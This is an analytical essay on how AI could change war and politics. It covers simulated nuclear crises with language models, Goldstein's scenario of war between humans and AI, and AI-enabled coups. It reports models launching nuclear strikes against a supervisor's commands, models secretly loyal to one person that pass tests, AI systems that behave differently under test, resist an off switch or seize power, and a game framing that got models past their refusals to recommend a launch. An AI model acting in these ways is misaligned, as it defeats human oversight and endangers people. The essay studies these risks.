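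In Gaza, too, two years of Israeli bombing with AI-assisted target lists ended in a negotiated ceasefire in October 2025. Israel recovered its last living hostages through that deal, and Hamas still controlled part of the territory.

A front that barely moves can still be an important political result. Russia has more than three times as many people as Ukraine and set out to control it. If drones are why Ukraine can still defend itself, they have helped to preserve a state. But in the spring of 2022, before either side had many FPV drones, Ukraine drove the Russian army back from Kyiv mainly with infantry, artillery and anti-tank missiles. Drones probably mattered much more from 2023, as Ukraine ran short first of shells and then of men.

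## What changes if machines decide as well as fight?

People chose to fight the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, even where software picked out the targets. But a government at war makes at least five kinds of decision, and it could hand any of them to a machine.

| Decision | Example of handing it over | Result by the first test |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a target | Software ranks buildings or people for attack | Continuity |
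| When to fire | A ship's defences shoot at missiles without waiting for the crew | Continuity, unless the shot starts a war |
| How to run a campaign | A system decides where to attack and what losses to accept | Continuity, while leaders can change the plan |
| Whether to go to war | A system answers a suspected missile attack by itself | Break, if nobody can stop it in time |
| What to fight for | A system decides that a province is worth a war | Break, if people cannot overrule it |

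An autonomous weapon chooses only its target and when to fire, and a government still decides what the war is about.

In practice these decisions affect one another. An automatic shot at the wrong aircraft could start a war that no government wanted. A campaign plan can also settle political questions. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II thought Britain might keep France out of the war, and told Moltke to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke answered that he could not, because the army had prepared to attack France first. Leaders might be told more often that a plan cannot be changed if a machine made it and their staff did not understand it. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, points out that people invented every existing theory of war, and asks how people could share in decisions if an AI system fought by ideas that only it could follow.

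People could also lose control by relying on machines' advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise does not cover the assessments and options that leaders read before they decide. A president who always approved the machine's recommendation, because nobody had time to check it, would have only formal control. By the first test, then, the break comes when people can no longer reverse a decision that starts a war or sets its aims, whoever signs the order.

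### Mattis and the automatic pilot

James Mattis had this possibility in mind when he questioned whether the nature of war is fixed. On 17 February 2018, a reporter asked him about AI on his flight home from Europe. Mehta, who covered the Pentagon for Defense News, recorded the answer. Mattis compared the nature of war to water because its ingredients had always been the same. They included technology, courage, fear and cowardice, and they had always made war unpredictable, but he was now less sure. If war ever ran "completely on automatic pilot" and "we're all spectators", he said, it would no longer serve a political purpose. In AFP's *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war* (2018), he adds that conflict is a social problem and needs human solutions.

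He was thinking aloud and said he did not have the answers, but his remarks contain an argument:

1. War serves political purposes.
2. Political purposes belong to people.
3. If war runs on automatic pilot, people are spectators.
4. It would then serve no political purpose, and would no longer be war as people have known it.

Clausewitz held that war serves political purposes, and most wars do. But fighting can outlast its purpose. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting in the Philippine jungle until 1974, and killed islanders, because he did not believe the Second World War had ended. He stopped when his former commander flew in and cancelled his orders. An automated force could carry on in the same way, on a much larger scale, if nobody had the authority or the password to call it off, and it would be killing people whether or not the fighting still met the definition of war.

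The premise that purposes belong to people is true of machines that pursue goals people gave them. A minefield, for example, still serves the army that laid it after the soldiers have gone home. The premise would fail if AI systems developed political aims of their own. War would then still serve a political purpose, though not necessarily a human one, and Mattis did not consider that case.

Mattis's weakest premise is the automatic pilot. An airliner on automatic pilot still goes where its passengers want to go, and the crew can switch the system off. Mattis himself called the unmanned aircraft the most misnamed weapon in the American arsenal, because flying one takes more people than flying an aircraft with a crew. Like Tesla, who imagined nations watching their machines fight, he left out that the spectators would be within range. People become mere spectators only if they can neither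 choose where a war goes nor stop it. Mattis's argument works in that case, which the first test describes.

### Passion, chance and policy

Automation could weaken political control long before removing it. In the same winter, F. G. Hoffman, in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, asked whether people set too high a standard for saying that war's nature has changed. If it changes only when passion, chance or policy disappears completely, it will probably never change. Hoffman looked instead at whether automation strengthens or weakens each one.

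He expects automated propaganda to let governments and their enemies stir up or calm a population's passions faster than before. But a public whose robots do the fighting may lose interest in it, and leaders may then find it easier to start wars over minor interests and let them drag on. Lin-Greenberg's drone experiments support the claim about starting wars.

Hoffman thinks chance will survive. Machines do not get tired or frightened, but they break down, learn the wrong lessons and react to each other in ways nobody planned, and an enemy can corrupt their data. This is a good answer to Compagnoni's suggestion that a very intelligent machine might meet almost no friction, at least if both sides have one, because neither machine could calculate what the other would do, even if it could calculate almost everything else.

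Policy is most at risk. Hoffman cites the Marine general James Cartwright, who predicted that military decisions would come to take microseconds. Leaders would then have to authorise some responses in advance, and Hoffman leaves open whether that delegates political direction, weakens it or eliminates it. The answer probably depends on the decision. Leaders can write a sensible rule in advance for shooting down a missile heading for a ship, but they would struggle to write one for recognising that an enemy is ready to make peace, because too much depends on events that have not happened yet.

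Hoffman ultimately sides with continuity. He writes that warfare will remain an instrument of policy as long as humans direct it, write the code, and field and maintain the machines. This argument is nearly circular, because it assumes that people will stay in charge. One of his conditions is already weaker than when he wrote, because programmers now leave much of the coding to AI. He also thought deep-learning AI was at least a decade away, but ChatGPT appeared about five years later.

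### Cheaper prediction

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, give a better reason to expect people to stay in charge. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what a blurred object in a photograph is, and machine learning has made it much easier. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome is worth. Lindsay explains the difference in a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Similarly, software might estimate that a building has an 80% chance of housing a command post and that ten civilians live upstairs, but someone would still have to decide whether hitting the target was worth killing them.

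Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as machines make prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, which makes people more important in war. In the same way, people buy more butter and jam when bread gets cheaper. The bombing of Iran fits their argument well, because software helped to find hundreds of targets but did not make up for old data about a school.

Lindsay adds that commercial AI depends on stable institutions. Companies agree on technical standards, courts enforce contracts, and customers behave much the same from week to week, which gives an AI system consistent data and a settled goal. War breaks out where these institutions are weak or absent, and enemies lie, surprise each other and attack each other's data. Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for automating a task with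 machine learning, to show how poorly suited war is to automation.

| Condition | Lindsay on war | Models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear inputs lead to clear outputs | Too many factors combine | Models can work from loose descriptions |
| Many examples exist | Wars are rare and each is different | Models need few examples of a particular task |
| Goals and feedback are clear | Aims are vague, disputed and changing | The problem remains |
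| The task needs no long reasoning or common sense | Command needs both | Models are much better at both |
| Nobody needs an explanation | Commanders must justify decisions | Models give reasons, which may not be the real ones |
| People tolerate errors | Often true, but not in nuclear operations | The problem remains for nuclear weapons |
| Conditions change slowly | Enemies keep changing their methods | The problem remains |
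| The task needs no physical skill | War is physically demanding | Drones avoid part of the problem |

The objections about reasoning, common sense and scarce examples have become much weaker since 2023, but the ones about disputed aims and changing enemies have weakened much less because they are more about war than software.

Lindsay gives the example of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Armed forces usually fix such software while using it. Programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships, and had left notes about faults on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A nuclear war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which is too short for such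 repairs. The same objection still applies to a language model that advises a president, however well it reasons.

Lindsay also doubts that victories by robots would settle much. A country that keeps fighting after losing soldiers shows how much it cares about a dispute, but losing robots shows only that it can afford them. However clever the robots are, its enemy may still attack civilians or prolong the war to find out how much suffering the country will accept.

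### Machines that also judge

Both arguments depend on people supplying the judgement. In 2023 Lindsay dismissed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, as "still just science fiction". But if machines can supply judgement too, they may lower the value of human judgement instead of raising it, much as cheap margarine reduces demand for butter even though cheaper bread increases it.

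Models already rank outcomes as Lindsay describes. In a 2026 simulation of nuclear crises, one model aimed to recover lost territory while avoiding nuclear war. Another accepted a high risk of escalation because it ranked looking weak as worse. Their instructions described the leaders they were playing but did not specify how much of one aim to give up for another.

Human judgement might still matter for a reason unrelated to skill. A patient decides whether to have an operation, even if the surgeon would choose better, because the patient has to live with the result. Citizens have a similar claim to decide on their country's wars. Goldfarb and Lindsay, however, were predicting who would decide, not who ought to. Their forecast is safest for systems that only predict, because a government that thought a machine had better judgement than its generals, and feared that its enemy already relied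 on one, would have a strong reason to let it decide.

### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody has observed a model managing a real crisis, so researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites research on wargames that relied heavily on older computer programs. These games were more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because the programs did not account for the non-material harms of war.

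One set of simulations tested five language models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each game, one model controlled eight countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. On each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict, and most escalated even when the game began without an incident. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

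Those models are now outdated, but newer ones had the same problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models, including early reasoning models such as o1. Models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

To judge such results, we need to know what people would have done in the same position. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the rest, the results depended heavily on the model and its instructions. A model's aggressiveness depended on whether it first wrote out a discussion among the players or stated their decisions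 directly. In the written discussions, the players hardly responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds made no real difference. Jensen and colleagues summarise the study as showing that models can be more aggressive than experts.

NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which players from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team. It concludes that AI can put sustained pressure on human decision-makers.

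### Payne's nuclear games

The most detailed simulation so far is in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

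On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an action and secretly chose one, which could differ from the one it announced. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with a more violent one. The rival did not learn that it was an accident. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

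| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model threatened a full strategic attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of an accident and once because Gemini chose it. After a nuclear-level move, the rival de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions, even when it was losing.

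Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. It usually held back in open-ended games and lost all of them to the other models, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear attack on what it described as strictly military targets, and an accident turned the attack into all-out war. Someone who had tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought it safe.

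The rules encouraged some of this. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, whereas a real government that struck first would have to expect retaliation. Payne also used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. No people played the same game, so the 95% cannot be compared with a human result.

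Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games should not be treated as wargames, because wargames are for studying how people decide and models playing each other supply information only about models. They are not surprised that models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The private meetings in which officials doubt those threats rarely appear in the texts that models learn from.

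This explanation is plausible, and it makes the results more worrying for anyone who takes a model's advice, because a model trained on governments' public threats but not their private doubts may give advice that takes the threats too literally. Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists.

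### Single questions instead of games

Jensen and colleagues tested advice more directly. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and put each one to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of recommending nuclear use, at 1.9%, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

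GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues but used them in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. Part of the gap between the studies arises because each game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31, counting both sides, so a 1.9% chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to it in about 45% of games. The rest of the gap, from 45% to 95%, presumably comes from the rules, the deadlines and rivals who escalated first. A crisis also involves a series of decisions, so the low rate for single answers is less reassuring than it looks.

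The advice was also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The study cannot show whether that was a mistake, since good advice for North Korea might differ from good advice for France.

The language and framing of a prompt also affect what models decide. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Simulations may therefore miss a safeguard that would work in real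 use, but they also show how easily someone could get round it. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more after prompts that emphasised coercion. The eight included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than the models in Payne's games but older than the best of late 2026.

A leader who wanted support for an attack could consult another model, reword the question or ask again. Leaders have always been able to look for more agreeable advisers, but a general who gave the opposite advice an hour later would have to explain why.

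### AI systems as parties to a war

In all these experiments, a model played a country that people had invented. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that fight for themselves. He assumes that their goals conflict with ours, that they can reason about what an opponent will do, and that together they have roughly as much power as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain with people.

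He expects goals to conflict because developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, and because more resources and freedom help with almost any goal. The systems would not need a government to fight. They might begin by going on strike at companies that employ them, then pool money, protect each other and eventually collect taxes. They might also start a civil war inside a weak state, as human rebels often do.

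Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, in which some peaceful deal is normally better for both sides than fighting. He thinks three obstacles to such deals would be unusually strong between people and AI systems.

People and AI systems might find it harder than countries do to agree on who would win a war between them. Countries can study each other's past wars and count each other's tanks. But people and AI systems have never fought a war, biological weapons might do nothing to software, and a score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory. People might also be overconfident, because many would refuse to believe that a machine could be an opponent. In a small example of this kind of misjudgement, models in Payne's games often identified the risk that a rival was about to launch a nuclear attack but still predicted restraint.

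**Shifts in power.** AI systems can improve much faster than countries grow, so people could not trust them to keep to today's deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the two sides dispute something worth 1 a year for two years, and that each side loses 0.1 in a war. People would have a 90% chance of winning this year but only 30% next year, and whoever wins a war this year keeps everything for both years. Fighting now is worth 1.7 to people (90% of 2, minus 0.1). If they keep the peace, they get at most 1 this year, even if the AI systems offer them everything. Next year the AI systems will accept no less than 0.6 (their 70% chance, minus 0.1), which leaves people 0.4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to people, so they do better by attacking now. The AI systems would promise to ask for less later, but nobody could hold them to it. The AI systems could also foresee the attack, so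 they might strike first.

Some of the most likely disputes would make this worse. AI systems would lose power by agreeing to an off switch, and people would lose power by letting AI systems improve themselves.

**Missing limits.** Enemies often keep a war limited by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to show it too. Human enemies can each threaten the other's cities, which gives both a reason to hold back. AI systems might have no cities or civilians, and their data centres might be in the middle of our cities. Payne's models were ready to use tactical nuclear weapons,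 which suggests that AI systems might not respect the boundary between conventional and nuclear weapons either.

People can run copies of an AI system through thousands of trials and examine its internal workings, which no country can do with its rivals, although a system that recognised a test might behave differently in it. Rapid improvement gives both sides a motive to attack early, as Goldstein argues, but it would also shorten the period when AI systems were roughly equal to humanity, leaving less time for the kind of war he describes. AI systems might also take different sides, since different countries and companies own them, so a war with people and machines on both sides seems more likely than one between humanity and AI.

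Goldstein draws all his causes of war from wars between people. He compares the fear of growing AI power with Sparta's fear of Athens. If he is right, an old theory would correctly predict a war that was still a break from past wars, because one of the parties would not be human and would have set its own aims.

Some of his remedies could increase the danger they are meant to reduce. He suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war would have a border to stop at. He also suggests giving them property rights and a place in democratic politics, so that they would have more to lose from fighting. These measures would make a bargain easier to reach, but they would also give AI systems land, money or influence that they could use if the bargain failed. Measuring what AI systems can do more accurately and limiting how fast they improve do not have this drawback.

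## What happens if rulers no longer need people to fight and work?

AI could also transform politics while remaining under full human control, because only a few people might control it. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, workers, taxpayers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. In the fifth century BC, an Athenian writer who disliked democracy admitted that the poor in his city deserved more power than the rich, because the poor rowed its warships. A ruler whose machines did the fighting and the work might not have to share power with anyone. How worrying this is depends partly on whether people won their rights because rulers needed them or for other reasons.

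### Soldiers, taxes and parliaments

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how war led to rights, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers wanted to win wars, not to build modern states or please their subjects. War took men, food and money, and the people who had these things hid them, rioted or rebelled. Taking everything by force was expensive, so rulers often bargained. They let assemblies approve taxes and courts hear complaints, and much later they paid pensions.

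Tilly did not think bargaining always led to freedom. Dutch merchants had money they could easily hide or move, so the Dutch Republic had to govern with their consent. The Russian tsars had few rich towns to tax, and got their soldiers by giving landlords power over serfs. In the twentieth century, many governments in poorer countries received weapons from a superpower or bought them with oil money. They could build strong armies without bargaining much with their own people, and several came under military rule. These governments are probably the closest precedent for a ruler with an army of machines.

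Foreign soldiers are another precedent. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) cites estimates that about half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers were foreigners. The republic still gave its merchants more say than almost any other state in Europe did, because the merchants paid the foreigners' wages. An army of machines would also cost money, so it matters whether ordinary people would still earn it.

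### Railways and the mass army

Onorato and colleagues studied why armies grew to millions of men and then shrank again. Before railways, an army had to bring its supplies by wagon or take them from the land it crossed, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could feed an army that size, and the telegraph let generals command it. Governments then filled these armies through universal conscription, and richer men could no longer buy their way out.

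The researchers collected figures on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. The average great power at war had about 180,000 soldiers in the eighteenth century, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. They then looked for jumps in army size at three dates, using 443 cases, each of which was one country at war in one year.

After 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war, armies were about two million men larger on average. The share of the population in uniform, which had averaged 1.6% in the eighteenth century, was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, around the time that cruise missiles became practical, the share fell back to roughly its pre-1859 level. The French Revolution, to which many scholars trace the mass army, made no measurable difference across the great powers as a group.

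The result for railways is fairly convincing, because countries with longer networks also mobilised more people, and governments rarely laid extra track in expectation of war. The result for missiles is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and nuclear weapons may explain part of the change, as Onorato and colleagues recognise. Even so, the age of the mass army seems to have lasted only about a century. If political rights had depended on mass armies, they should have weakened since the 1970s.

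### Taxes on the rich

The clearest evidence that mass armies gave ordinary people bargaining power comes from taxes. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that mass warfare created a demand to tax the wealthy so that they shared the burden with the poor men who were conscripted.

The same researchers tested this on inheritance taxes, using two centuries of data from 19 countries, according to the political science website Good Authority. They compared tax changes in countries that mobilised for a mass war with changes over the same years in countries that did not. Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, report very strong evidence that mobilisation raised these taxes and little evidence that extending the vote did. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about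 income tax, in work quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She found that wars in which more than 2% of the population served led to large increases in the top rate.

A government fighting for survival also needs money, and the rich have most of it, so some of these tax increases would have happened without any argument about fairness. Conscription seems to have given the poor a good argument for taxing the rich, but Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised those taxes only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it.

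The argument lost force after the wars. As people forgot them, supporters of high taxes on the rich had to defend their position, according to *Taxing the Rich*, EuropeNow's review of a later book by Scheve and Stasavage. By 1988 the top American tax rate had fallen to 28%. Econlib, a free-market website, welcomed the book because its reviewer reasoned that modern weapons have made mass armies obsolete, so very high taxes on the rich will not come back.

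### Soldiers and the vote

Several extensions of the vote came during or just after wars. About four in ten British men could not vote before the First World War. A 1918 law gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to servicemen from the age of 19, and to most women over 30. A 1912 Italian law let illiterate men vote at 21 if they had served in the army and at 30 if they had not. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was still drafting 19-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

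The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni proposed an explanation in "War and Endogenous Democracy" (2008). Conscripts fight hard only if they expect to gain from victory, and an elite may break its promises once the war is over. Frederick William III of Prussia, for example, promised his people a constitution in 1815, during the last campaign against Napoleon, and never granted one. Giving soldiers the vote makes a promise of reward credible, because they can then vote themselves a share of the country's wealth. But the theory fits badly with the research on inheritance taxes, which found that the vote did little to make the rich pay more.

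The timing also varies widely between countries. The table compares the dates that Onorato and colleagues give for universal conscription with the dates when nearly all men could vote.

| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 1813 | 1849, but richer men's votes counted for more until 1918 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917, for one free election whose result the Bolsheviks overturned |
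| France | 1905, and briefly in 1793–94 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |
| China | 1953 | No free national elections |

Universal male suffrage came two years after conscription in Britain and 52 years after it in Japan. In France, men could vote long before the army stopped exempting the better-off. Dictatorships have also conscripted people on a huge scale without giving them any say in government. North Korea keeps nearly 5% of its population in uniform, one of the highest shares in the world, and the same family has ruled it since 1948.

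Democracies have ended conscription without taking the vote away from the young men they stopped drafting. Britain did so in 1960 and the United States in 1973.

### How much of the argument survives

Being needed as a soldier is therefore neither enough to win political rights nor necessary to keep them. It seems to have helped most where parliaments, parties and trade unions already existed and could use the government's need for soldiers to demand rights. North Korea also needs its conscripts, but they have no safe way to bargain.

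The democracies that ended conscription are also a weaker counter-example than they look, because their governments stopped needing most young men as soldiers but still needed them as workers and taxpayers. Rich countries still raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, most of which comes out of wages. No large country has ever been able to do without its people in both the army and the economy, so there is no direct historical test.

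The power to refuse has mattered most in emergencies. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The regular army would not fire on them, but civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and workers went on strike. He gave up within five days. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, and campaigns of both kinds did much better when soldiers or police changed sides.

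The case for a break follows from these examples. If machines fight, no soldier can change sides, and if machines also police the streets, run the offices and produce the goods, a general strike will not hurt the ruler. Elections and courts might continue for a while out of habit, but rulers would no longer have to fear soldiers or strikers if they ignored a vote or a ruling.

At present no ruler is close to this position. Ukraine uses ground robots by the thousand and is still desperately short of infantry.

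### Coups without soldiers

In a 2025 report published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. In the simplest case, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He could defend each step as a way to save money or keep up with an enemy. If he ordered human troops to close the legislature, some might refuse, but machines trained to follow him would do it.

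The loyalty could also be secret. Someone senior at an AI company might train a model to serve him while behaving normally in every test. If that model then helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on, and armed forces could end up using systems that secretly served him. Controlling a small part of an automated army might be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

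Davidson and his co-authors also consider a company or government agency that has much better AI than anyone else for a while. Its leaders could set millions of copies of that AI to work on hacking, weapons and political strategy before outsiders knew such abilities existed.

The report proposes safeguards against all of this. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. Governments could buy from several suppliers and make sure that no single official commands all the military AI. These safeguards seem workable while many people are watching, but they would be harder to maintain in a laboratory where AI did most of the research, because fewer people could discover a secret. A head of state might also order the developers to remove the refusals.

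Kapp's failure suggests a further limit on such coups. He had enough troops to take the capital but could not make anyone work. A plotter with a robot army would face the same problem as long as power stations, ports and hospitals needed people to run them. Military automation would therefore be much more dangerous once the rest of the economy had been automated.

All of these plots assume that developers can make an AI system reliably loyal to somebody. Goldstein's war between people and AI assumes instead that developers cannot reliably give AI the goals they want. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* thinks that an attempted coup could combine the two dangers. The plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to keep them in check. Systems with aims of their own might then keep that power.

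### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if nobody plots to bring this about and no AI system wants power.

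Each step would make sense to the person who took it. A firm replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and competitors who keep their staff go out of business. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it listens more to the companies. Automated police and offices leave it with fewer employees who might object. The companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A country that tries to slow its adoption of AI falls behind its rivals. People might still vote, but a government would lose little by disappointing them.

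Oil gives some idea of what happens when a state no longer depends on taxing its citizens' wages. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries such as Norway and Saudi Arabia. They followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

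This is encouraging for established democracies, but oil revenue replaced only the taxpayers. Norway still needed police officers, soldiers and nurses, who could all vote and go on strike.

Pensioners are perhaps a better example. Most of them neither fight nor work, yet they are among the most powerful groups in rich democracies because they vote in large numbers. Citizens who no longer worked could likewise keep their votes, and could own a share of the machines through public funds. Kulveit and his colleagues doubt that legal rights would be enough, because the states that enforce them would be under the pressures the paper describes. Today's workers also have a selfish reason to treat pensioners well, since they expect to grow old, whereas the owners of an automated economy would not expect to become unemployed labourers.

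Another objection is that people would have AI advisers too, which could warn them early and help them organise. That could help considerably if the advisers were loyal to their users. But a warning does not remove the incentive to automate. A manager who understands the danger may still replace the staff because competing firms are doing it.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Evidence from China suggests that AI already helps the government control its people. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news reports of more than 9,000 protests and other incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases. Local police bought more facial recognition software and more cameras in the months after unrest in their area.

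To test whether the software worked, the researchers used the weather, which affects how much people protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less protest in places that had bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. The companies that won the police contracts also went on to produce more software, including software for private customers. Repression therefore helped to pay for innovation, which counts against the view that dictatorships will fall behind in AI because they are unfree.

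The study measured local incidents that reached the news, so it cannot show what would happen in a national crisis. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules, in streets full of cameras. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks, although police later tracked down some protesters.

Facial recognition mainly replaces the people who carry out surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Software can do much of this work without getting bored or sympathising with the people it watches. But somebody still has to make the arrests. On the night in Leipzig, the East German state had plenty of informers but lacked men who would open fire.

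### Could one government's lead last?

A ruler who no longer needed his own people would still have to deal with other countries. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and achieved little, but those who think AI could give one country lasting dominance argue that it is different because it can speed up its own development. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's abilities double every six months and a rival is six months behind, so the leader is twice as capable. If AI research then speeds up until abilities double every month, the same six-month lag makes the leader 64 times as capable.

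The leader would have to turn that advantage into factories and weapons before the rival reached the same acceleration. These take longer to build than software takes to improve, and a large build-up is hard to hide. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects, or threaten to bomb its data centres, rather than let it become dominant. A country with nuclear weapons could also threaten retaliation as long as its missiles could survive a first strike.

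Imitation is another obstacle. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A trained model is also a computer file, so a spy who copies it gets the whole thing. The Soviet Union, by contrast, needed years to build an atomic bomb even with stolen designs. A stolen model is less useful to a country without enough chips to run it, and chips are much harder to copy.

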